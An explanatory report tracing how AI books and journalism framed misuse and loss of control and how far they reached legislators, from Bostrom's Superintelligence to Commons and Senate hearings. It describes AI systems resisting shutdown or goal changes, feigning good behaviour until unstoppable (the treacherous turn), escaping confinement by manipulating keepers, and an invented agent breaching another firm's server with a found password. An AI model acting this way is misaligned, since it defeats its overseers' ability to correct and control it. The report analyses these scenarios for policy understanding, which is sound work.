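# Misuse and loss of control in popular AI books and journalism, and their influence on lawmakers, 2014 to 2026

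## What misuse and loss of control mean, and how a book can influence a lawmaker

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. Since 2014, books and journalism for general readers have warned mainly of two dangers from AI: misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them. Many authors warn of both.

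Lawmakers took up the subject in the same years. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed to dozens of hearings and nearly 20 national AI plans. It is hard to tell how much the books contributed to this, or to later laws, because an author and a legislator may both be reacting to the same event.

### Who intends the harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to cause harm. A scammer who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account misuses AI, and so does a terrorist who gets a model's advice on growing a pathogen.

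Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The usual explanation is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Developers train modern models on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so a model can learn a goal that fits the training but not the intention. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent (an AI system that acts on its own towards a goal) that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

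*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the AI system has bad intent. "Intent" is a loose word for a machine. The paper defines misalignment as the system "knowingly" causing harm, but uses the word broadly enough to include a bias that the model merely absorbed in training. A simpler practical test is whether a human wanted the outcome.

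The Korean internet company NAVER also sorts the harms people fear from AI into "loss of control" and "misuse", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But loss of control has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions and found disagreement over how capable the system must be and whether people could ever regain control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as worded in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the danger as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, which need not be permanent. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviation, which does some harm and is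 fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

### The remedies

The remedies for misuse keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious users and limit the most capable systems to vetted customers. They can also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Firms that synthesise DNA can screen their orders.

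The main remedies for loss of control are alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and oversight, which tries to catch them when they do not. In case alignment fails, Shah and colleagues also propose treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Authors who doubt that researchers will solve alignment in time call for a halt to AI development.

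Some measures reduce both risks. Good security around the weights stops people from stealing them and keeps a system from copying itself out. Other measures can reduce one risk while raising the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment techniques can raise the risk of misuse, because whoever holds them can fit an AI system's goals to their own preferences, good or bad.

### Two invented cases

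A man with a grudge and some college chemistry asks a chatbot to help him make a nerve agent. The intent is his, so this is misuse, and a model that did exactly what he wanted would be the most dangerous kind. The important quantity is uplift, the ability an AI system gives someone trying to do harm beyond what they would have without it. The uplift is close to zero if the chatbot repeats a library textbook, but may be large if it works out why his batches keep failing. To hurt anyone, he would have to get past the model's refusal, the company's monitoring, the supplier who sells the ingredients, and the difficulty of the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much material barriers still hold such people back. They also record that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

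In the second case, no one intends harm. A software company tells an agent to speed up its tests overnight. The agent lacks some data, so it uses a password it finds in an old file to enter another firm's server, which nobody told it to do. Its training rewarded finishing the job more reliably than staying within bounds, the company left the password where the agent could read it, and no one was watching the logs. The remedies are better training, narrower permissions and closer monitoring.

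Whether the company has lost control depends on the definition. If the test is whether people can still stop the agent, the company keeps control when an engineer reads the log in the morning, cancels the password and shuts the agent down. It loses control if the agent has copied itself to machines the company cannot reach. In the first case the agent was still misaligned, and Stix and colleagues would probably call the event a deviation. Authors who fear the worst argue that a more advanced system would resist the engineer, and much of their case depends on that claim. The bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly. In the definition that Stix and colleagues reproduce, it is enough that a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", so the break-in counts even if the engineer ends it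 within a minute.

Suppose instead that a burglar had rented the agent and told it to get into the server. The log might look much the same, but the case would be misuse. An investigator has to know what instruction the agent received to tell the difference.

### Cases that fit neither cleanly

When a company or government uses AI to seize power, it is misuse in the sense that someone intends the harm. But Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's intent, which wouldn't cover cases where the developer is the one seizing power, as it may be. The usual remedy for misuse is to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. This protects the public from terrorists, but it also helps those few seize power if they turn out to be untrustworthy.

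In an accident, no actor intends harm. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to deal with most such mistakes. Negligence is harder to classify. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

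Competitive pressure spreads responsibility further. Each company or army may cut corners because its rivals do, though none wants the result. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave destabilised nuclear deterrence as an example of a risk that the split between misuse and accident leaves out. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by whose actions cause them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. One of its categories covers harm for which no one in particular is responsible. Its example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

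Present harms, the damage AI already does, don't all belong to one category. Fraud is misuse, but other harms are neither misuse nor loss of control. For example, American health-care software ranked patients by their past medical costs. Less money had been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software picked out fewer than half of the black patients it should have picked for extra care. Nobody intended that, and the hospitals could have switched the software off at any time.

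### Frames, and four questions to ask of a book

A frame is a way of presenting a problem that picks out a cause, someone responsible and a remedy. The standard account comes from Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces his definition, in which to frame is to select some aspects of reality and "make them more salient in a communicating text". His example is American news during the cold war, when reporters presented foreign civil wars as the work of communist rebels and US support for the other side as the answer. An accurate frame can still steer the reader because it leaves out other causes. A journalist could present the server story as one about careless managers or one about a machine escaping human control. Both versions could be factually correct, but they would leave a legislator with different bills in mind.

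Four questions bring out the frame of any book about AI danger:

- Who causes the harm?
- What has to fail before the harm happens?
- What remedy does the author propose?
- How much space does each danger get?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is a useful test case. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it for a wide audience and sort the risks into four categories by cause. The table gives their answers and the length of each part, counted from the page on which it starts.

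| Category | Who causes the harm | What has to fail | Main remedies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People who intend it | Limits on access to dangerous models, and defences such as early detection of disease | Restricted access, biosecurity, legal liability for developers | 7 pages |
| AI race | Rival states and companies under pressure | Cooperation between rivals | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI | 12 pages |
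| Organisational risks | Developers who make mistakes | Safety culture and layers of defence inside the company | Outside testing, audits, better information security | 9 pages |
| Rogue AIs | The AI systems themselves | People's ability to set a system's goals and to notice deception | Avoiding the riskiest uses, an international off-switch, research on control | 9 pages |

Malicious use and rogue AIs get similar amounts of space, and the AI race gets more than either. This fits the researchers' judgement that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

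The page counts are rough because the categories overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents as malicious use. They also include the seizure of power there, as "top-down" misuse. Their section on the AI race describes people handing over one decision after another until they depend on machines they no longer direct. This is a loss of control in the ordinary sense, though competition causes it. The definitions above identify misuse by its cause and loss of control by its outcome, so one story can fit both. Anyone sorting a book's pages therefore has to choose whether to go by cause or outcome.

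The fourth question must also cover what an author leaves out. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, keeps the four categories but omits many present harms, including misinformation and privacy breaches. His reason is that others already cover them well. Bengio and colleagues likewise narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems and dropped the previous year's treatment of bias, privacy and copyright.

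### Signs that a book influenced a lawmaker

Much of the evidence comes from hearings. In the US Congress, a hearing is a session in which committee members question invited witnesses, creating a public record. Witnesses usually submit a written statement and speak for a few minutes before taking questions. Members can use a hearing to draw out facts, force an executive to answer in public and show that they care about a subject. A hearing cannot make law, because both chambers must pass a bill and the president must normally sign it. Many hearings lead to no bill. Select committees in the British parliament also question witnesses and publish reports. The government replies to these reports but does not have to act on them.

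Four marks suggest that a book or article reached a lawmaker:

- Someone names the work in the record, for instance in a question, a committee report or a speech. This proves awareness. A member may cite a book as decoration, or in order to reject it.
- The author testifies. The argument then reaches the members directly, but committees choose their witnesses, often because someone there already wants that view aired.
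- The author's vocabulary turns up in questions or bills. This is weak evidence when the words are common property. "Loss of control" appears in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, in a Californian statute and in the EU code, as Stix and colleagues note, and it was in wide technical use before any of them.
- An official credits the work with a change of mind or a decision. This is the most direct mark, though politicians also hand out credit as a courtesy. In 2023 Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak agreed to work together on AI safety and cited a warning from AI's pioneers the week before, as Critch and Russell report. The warning was a single sentence about extinction, which many scientists and executives had signed.

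Even when a bill closely matches a book, its ideas may have come from elsewhere. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people, including legislators, could see for themselves what AI did. Companies and campaign groups lobby in private and leave few records. Lawmakers can also learn from incidents, such as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Company executives have testified too, so a senator may learn of a danger from the head of an AI firm rather than from a book.

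These explanations can also combine with a book's influence. A lobbyist can hand out copies, and an executive's testimony may draw on a book without anyone mentioning its author. The best check is whether the lawmaker repeats something specific to the author, such as an unusual remedy or a distinctive example, and then whether the lawmaker held the same view before the book came out. If so, the lawmaker may have taken only a useful quotation from it.

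## 2014 to 2017: Superintelligence and the first official replies

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford University, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied threats to humanity's survival. Novelists and a few mathematicians had imagined machines escaping human control long before, and much of Bostrom's material came from specialist papers of the previous decade, some of them his own. The book combines this material into one argument, almost all of it about loss of control.

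### Bostrom's argument

The book centres on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could apply superhuman planning to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Readers tend to expect a very intelligent machine to be wise as well, because the intelligent beings they know are people, who have similar bodies, upbringings and emotions. A machine has none of these by default.

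Most final goals nevertheless lead to similar intermediate ones, and Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible will make fewer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to stop people from changing its goal, to become more intelligent and to gather raw materials. In another of his examples, a machine set to prove a famous mathematical conjecture turns the Earth into computing hardware. It is a danger to people because they might interfere and it can use the matter they are made of, even though it has no hostility toward them.

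Bostrom argues that a developer could not establish that such a machine is safe by keeping it in isolation until it had a long record of good conduct. A machine with harmful goals, if it understood its situation, would also behave well in isolation, because bad behaviour would get it shut down or altered. It would drop the pretence once nobody could stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. He adds that experience with weak systems could make matters worse. If each smarter generation turns out safer than the last, as might happen with driverless cars, people will come to regard intelligence itself as a safety feature.

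The last step concerns speed. Bostrom writes the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. Past some point the system itself supplies most of it, so each gain adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Bostrom thought the move from roughly human ability to superintelligence was more likely to take days, months or a few years than decades. A project with a modest lead could then finish before its nearest rival had begun. It would have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage,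 meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. If its system had the wrong goals, no rival could stop it and nobody would get a second attempt.

Critics can challenge each of these steps separately. Orthogonality concerns only what is possible, and developers choose goals deliberately, so Bostrom also has to claim that people cannot easily specify what they want. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin, and each fix to the instruction may leave another loophole. The decisive advantage depends on a fast takeoff. If takeoff is slow, several projects might reach superintelligence at around the same time, an outcome Bostrom discusses in a separate chapter. The treacherous turn is the hardest step to test, because good behaviour is not evidence against it. The argument for it would be much weaker if researchers could inspect a system's goals directly instead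 of inferring them from its behaviour.

The most common objection to Bostrom's argument at the time was about dates. Bostrom reported surveys of researchers that put the odds of human-level AI by about 2040 at 50%. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought those surveys had sampled the wrong people. In 2016 he surveyed the fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years or never to arrive. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review, where Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date.

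Bostrom divides the remedies into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it pursues. Capability control includes sealing the system off from the outside and fitting tripwires that shut it down if they detect signs of danger. He regards this as a stopgap, since a superintelligence would probably find a way out, and puts more hope in giving the system the right goals before the takeoff.

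### How much the book says about misuse

None of the book's fifteen chapters is about people misusing AI, though the chapter on control does consider untrustworthy developers. In it, Bostrom separates the risk that a project's developers act against its sponsors' interests from the risk that the AI system acts against the project's. He covers the first risk briefly, because organisations already have defences against it, such as background checks and independent monitors, and spends the rest of the chapter on the second.

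Bostrom also saw that an obedient superintelligence would give its owners a decisive advantage. A government or company could use it to create a singleton, his word for a world order with one decision-maker. He did not consider this bad in itself, since a single authority could also end wars and arms races. To guard against selfish owners, he proposed a norm, the "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Near the end he describes a race in which rival teams skimp on safety to finish first. Even in this scenario, the catastrophe comes from a badly controlled machine, and the rivals are at fault for rushing. He asked much more of researchers than of legislators.

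### Sales, Musk and the open letter

The Daily Telegraph's reviewer called *Superintelligence* a hard read, but it ranked 17th on the New York Times list of best-selling science books for August 2014. Reviewers in the Guardian and the Economist thought superintelligent AI was a distant prospect but worth taking seriously.

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave the book far more publicity than any reviewer. In early August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and newspapers reported the comparison. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". But he was already worried before the book went on sale. In June 2014 he told the television channel CNBC that he had invested in an AI company partly to keep an eye on a technology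 that might turn out dangerous, and he brought up the *Terminator* films. Bostrom may have sharpened Musk's view but cannot have been its only source, unless Musk had already read him in another form.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded the year before, published an open letter on research priorities. Bostrom, Musk and Stephen Hawking signed it. The letter was mild enough that many AI researchers who did not expect superintelligence soon signed it too. It asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and proposed no law. The accompanying paper covered jobs, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, as well as the control of superintelligence, for which it cited Bostrom. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. At the end of the year he founded the research company OpenAI with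 several others, including Sam Altman, who also admired the book.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure whether the press had become more frightened of AI. They collected more than three million articles that the New York Times had published since January 1986 and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers rated how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how hopeful or gloomy it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern on the list was loss of control, illustrated by Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

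The share of articles that mentioned AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, more than four years before Bostrom's book came out. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control had risen to more than three times its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on the same data, ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise.

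This trend is based on only 231 mentions of losing control, which the workers found in thirty years of coverage. Because mentions were so rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if a single worker ticked the box. They tested that rule on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that about one tick in five was wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed some 40% of the genuine cases.

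The study offers little evidence that Bostrom started the trend. One of its examples is a 2009 Times article about scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired their panel. The example for 2015 is an article about the fears of Musk and Hawking, so by then the Times was treating the worries of famous people as news. The study also can't show whether fear of misuse grew more slowly than fear of losing control, because its list had no category for use by criminals or terrorists. The closest category was military applications.

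### Obama's answer

In October 2016 the magazine Wired published a conversation with President Barack Obama. Its editor, Scott Dadich, told Obama that Musk and Bostrom feared AI might outpace people's ability to understand it, and asked what to do. Obama turned to misuse, such as someone using a specialised system to manipulate the stock market or obtain nuclear launch codes. He said he had told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry instead about hostile actors breaking into systems. On general AI, he joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

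Bostrom had reached the president if being named is the test, but only the interviewer named him, and the president was not persuaded. Pulling the power cord is the remedy that a treacherous turn is meant to get around, because a system that expects it has a reason to give no warning.

The White House published a report on the future of AI in the same month. It attributed the recent alarm about superintelligence to statements by influential figures in industry, and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. It recommended tackling existing safety, security and privacy problems, partly to prepare for larger ones.

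### The House of Commons inquiry

British MPs gave the subject more time. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) is the transcript of their first session, held on 24 May 2016. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, began by quoting Musk's remark about the demon. She later asked whether it helped the debate for Hawking and other scientists to call AI potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Nick Jennings, speaking for the Royal Society, told her that general AI was an extremely long way off.

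Bostrom's institute sent written evidence jointly with three like-minded organisations, including Tegmark's institute, and one of its research fellows, Owen Cotton-Barratt, testified. He said that the average expert in surveys gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He said it was too early for definitive answers, and instead of asking for a law on superintelligence, he recommended that legislators write near-term rules that would still work if systems became far more capable. When Matt Warman asked whether Britain needed a council for AI ethics, Cotton-Barratt said that the council the government was already planning for data science was probably enough for now.

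Several questions came close to the problem of misalignment. Jim Dowd asked how anyone could be sure that an AI system was learning what its makers intended. Graham Stringer asked how people could control a system without knowing why it reached its decisions. Chris Green asked how engineers would achieve "a value alignment in some way between the system and our moral codes". Researchers already used the term "value alignment", so his question is weak evidence of Bostrom's influence. Green also raised misuse by the state, citing the film *Demolition Man* and George Orwell. He described a government using AI to monitor what people say until it limits what they think. Cotton-Barratt said the danger was real, but greater in countries less democratic than Britain.

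The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in October 2016. Early in the report, the MPs quote a warning by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The footnote dates the article containing the warning to June 2014, about two weeks before *Superintelligence* went on sale, so the warning could reach the committee without the book. The MPs say they held the inquiry because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when they asked for one. They call it a watershed that AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go that March.

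In their summary, the MPs called for continuing attention to bias in AI systems, the transparency of their decisions, and ways of verifying that they work as intended. Only verification bears directly on loss of control, and the MPs present it as an engineering problem. They recommended a standing commission on AI to advise the government. According to Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee calls for proactive measures to tackle challenges related to artificial intelligence*, they thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation. At the launch, Tania Mathias, the interim chair by then, tried to calm concerns about AI, remarking that it had some way to go before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*, as reported in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

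UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page lists a government response from January 2017 and a letter about the proposed commission from the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Ministers did not create the commission as the MPs had described it. In November 2017 they announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which is closer to the council that Warman and Cotton-Barratt had discussed than to anything in Bostrom's book.

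### "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"

On 30 November 2016, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing on AI before a Senate subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. His office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calls it the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI. The fullest account is *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), from the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments. Cruz mentioned Skynet and asked whether Musk's fear of summoning a demon was justified. The panel answered that current AI posed no imminent threat, but that it was time to start thinking about the problem. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called existing systems "idiot savants".

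Eric Horvitz, who had measured the newspapers' fears, was a witness as head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. A day earlier, Gizmodo had repeated his 2015 remark to the BBC that he did not think people would lose control of AI. His written testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), was more careful. In one paragraph he described attacks on AI systems by "malevolent actors", actions that designers had not foreseen, and the fear that a system might modify its own machinery, all as subjects for research. He discussed bias, including in software that advises judges on bail, and systems that could influence people's beliefs without their noticing in separate passages.

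Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer of OpenAI, had the closest tie to Musk, whom he named in his statement as one of the company's two chairs. Brockman asked for more money for basic research, public contests to measure progress, and closer coordination between industry and government on safety, security and ethics. He cited only three government reports and a research paper on AI safety. He told the senators that general AI might be ten to a hundred years away, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016).

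Moore mentioned misuse, warning that AI was "available to the bad guys too". His remedy was for the United States to stay ahead, and his written statement (Moore, 2016) is largely about winning an international "war for talent". Nobody in these accounts proposed keeping powerful systems away from the public. Brockman named the loss of openness as the biggest risk, a position nearly opposite to the access limits that later became the standard answer to misuse.

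Cruz quoted Musk, but according to CRA the members were more interested in competition with China and Russia and in removing barriers to innovation. The recommendation they heard most often was to fund basic research. A year later, in December 2017, another subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on machine learning, printed as *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). That month, members of both chambers introduced a bill to create a federal committee to advise on AI, including its effects on competitiveness, jobs, bias and privacy. The bill did not become law.

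### Musk and the governors

In July 2017, Musk told the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and that governments should regulate it before a disaster rather than after one. He gave the example of a system told to maximise the value of a share portfolio, which could buy defence stocks, sell consumer stocks and then start a war using fake news and forged messages. As in Bostrom's paperclip example, the instruction is harmless and the damage comes from how the system carries it out.

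Musk wanted a regulator that would first learn what companies were doing and then write rules, as agencies do for aircraft and medicines. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, objected that he could not see what to regulate before anyone knew what they were dealing with. The National Governors Association cannot make law, and the argument continued in the press, where Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called warnings like Musk's irresponsible.

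Of the four official occasions, this one provides the best evidence of a path from Bostrom to officials, which ran through a billionaire who had publicly recommended his book. Blackwood and Cruz took up the demon and Skynet, neither of which comes from Bostrom. The arguments specific to Bostrom, such as the machine that behaves well in order to be released, barely appeared in either chair's questions.

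### O'Neil and Tegmark: other people to blame

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked for a hedge fund, published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in September 2016. Her "weapons" are opaque, large-scale and harmful scoring systems that already ran parts of American life. One system in Washington, DC, rated teachers partly by their pupils' test results, and the school district dismissed a teacher whom her principal and the parents admired. Others estimated the chance that a prisoner would reoffend, sent police back to the poor districts where they had already made most arrests, or screened out job applicants with personality tests. In these cases, managers trust a score, the people it hurts cannot challenge it, and the company that sells it has no reason to check it. None of the cases involves a machine resisting people. O'Neil proposed independent audits and an extension of existing laws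 on credit, discrimination and health data.

Bias was prominent in the Commons report and came up at the Senate hearing, but O'Neil's book can hardly have been the cause. It came out after the MPs had finished their hearings, one week before they approved their report for printing. In May, the news organisation ProPublica had published its investigation of racial bias in software that scored criminal defendants, and fairness researchers already had their own conference, which Horvitz cited to the senators. O'Neil and Bostrom wrote for overlapping audiences about nominally the same machines, as a split between ethics researchers and safety researchers was starting to show.

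Tegmark's *Life 3.0* appeared in August 2017, after all four official occasions. It opens with a short story in which a group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, secretly builds an AI system called Prometheus and keeps it cut off from the internet. They use it to earn money from online piecework, then to produce films, then to invent products that they sell through front companies. With the profits they buy news channels, win the public's trust, steer elections and end up running the world. The Omegas mean well and Prometheus does what they tell it, but they take power without being elected.

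By this report's definitions, this is misuse, and readers encounter it before any rebellion by a machine. Tegmark retells the story with changes in a later chapter. In one version the person in charge wants a dictatorship. In others Prometheus escapes, for example by manipulating a keeper or hacking its way out, and takes over for itself. Tegmark then sketches twelve possible futures, some with people in control and some without, and asks readers which they would prefer. He gives comparable weight to who owns a superintelligence and whether anyone can control it, whereas Bostrom treated ownership as secondary.

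Tegmark, who gave a Senate briefing in 2026, also had the clearest influence on a legislature from these years, through a conference rather than his book *Life 3.0*. His institute held the conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where researchers drew up 23 principles for AI, including shared benefit, human control over what people delegate to machines, and strict safeguards on systems that improve themselves. In August 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles by name in a non-binding resolution. Obama listed *Life 3.0* among his favourite books of 2018, almost two years after leaving office.

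### Stories that are easy to retell

Some scholars came to think that these books were too effective as stories. Bostrom opens his with a fable about sparrows who set out to raise an owl as a servant and ignore the one bird who asks how they will tame it. In the summer of 2020, researchers at York and Queen Mary universities interviewed 25 academics who worked on AI and its future. One of them, from the arts and humanities, praised the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books and said they made it easy to talk about advanced AI going wrong, but added that being easy to discuss did not make it the greatest risk. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, report that their interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that it drew attention away from other matters.

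This is expert opinion, and only one interviewee named the two books. Chubb and colleagues say they studied what such people believe about the dominant stories, and did not measure the stories themselves. Nearly all the interviewees also regarded superintelligence as fiction, but they were speaking two years before ChatGPT. The official record of 2016 only partly supports the complaint. Legislators mentioned demons and film robots when they introduced the subject, but they spent much of their time on skills, research funding and foreign competition.

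## 2018 to 2022: books about weapons, rival states and the control problem

Researchers met in Oxford in February 2017 to discuss the deliberate misuse of AI, which nobody had yet studied as a whole. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out their conclusions a year later. Its 26 co-authors included three researchers from OpenAI and several from Bostrom's institute, which the public knew mainly for its warnings about loss of control. The report covered only attempts to harm others with technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and races in which rivals neglect safety.

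### Three changes in the threat

Existing threats grow because AI lowers the cost of skilled work. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker sends a message that seems to come from the victim's friend or colleague. The attacker has to choose a victim, study that person's contacts and write something plausible. If software does the research and writing, more people can attempt the attack, even without speaking the victim's language, and poorer victims become worth targeting.

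New threats appear where AI can do what no person can, such as steering every drone in a large swarm. They also appear where defenders rely on AI systems that have their own weaknesses. For example, altering a few pixels in the image of a stop sign could make a driverless car misread it.

Attackers have usually had to choose between many crude attacks and a few well-aimed ones. Automation weakens that trade-off, so Brundage and colleagues also expected typical attacks to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

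*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018, sorts the threats into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, physical security covers attacks on people and infrastructure, and political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings. An invented police report illustrates the physical domain. A cleaning robot enters the car park of a German ministry at night. It is the same model that the ministry uses, so it follows the ministry's robots into a lift and spends the next day sweeping corridors with them. When its camera recognises the finance minister, it drives towards her and a hidden bomb explodes. The police trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where someone bought it with cash. Every component is an ordinary product, and the robot does what its owner wants while the killer is nowhere near the scene.

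Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and their evidence came from security researchers' tests of what was possible. In 2019 a thief used an AI imitation of a chief executive's voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy firm, according to the firm's insurer. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) described AI as a turning point for the field.

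The most contentious remedy concerned openness, which Brockman had defended to the Senate in 2016. Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers might assess the risks of some results before publishing them, or let customers use a system without giving them its inner workings. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text, and held back the full version for nine months because of possible malicious use. Jack Clark, one of the report's co-authors, ran OpenAI's policy work, so the report's ideas could reach the company directly.

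Near the end of their report, Brundage and colleagues cite Bostrom's point that intelligence can serve almost any goal, but they worry that a criminal could take a powerful system and choose its goal.

### Soldiers and states

Tegmark's institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had already dramatised one kind of misuse in *Slaughterbots*, a short film from November 2017. It begins with a salesman demonstrating a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill politicians and student activists. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva who were discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, but the diplomats did not agree on a ban.

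Paul Scharre, another co-author of the malicious use report, thought the film was misleading. He objected in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that it assumed governments would mass-produce such drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and find no defence against them. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied that the danger lay in scale, because weapons that need no operators would let one person launch a huge number of them.

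Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, wrote *Army of None* (2018) about what happens when armies hand decisions to machines. He recalls a girl of about six whom enemy fighters in Afghanistan sent to scout his team's position. The laws of war allowed the soldiers to shoot a scout, but none of them considered it, and Scharre doubts that a machine following those laws would have held back. He also describes a "flash war", in which two countries' weapons react to each other faster than commanders can intervene, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. Although the book is about soldiers using weapons, a flash war is a kind of loss of control, one that nobody intends and that requires neither superintelligence nor hidden goals.

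Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China and then become an investor there, focused on states and companies in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He argued that the main discoveries had already been made and that the advantage now belonged to whoever had the most data and the hungriest entrepreneurs, which favoured China. He compared the effect of AlphaGo's victories on China to the effect on America of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Lee worried most about unemployment and disliked comparisons with an arms race, but people could repeat his title more easily than his argument.

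### Russell's two chapters

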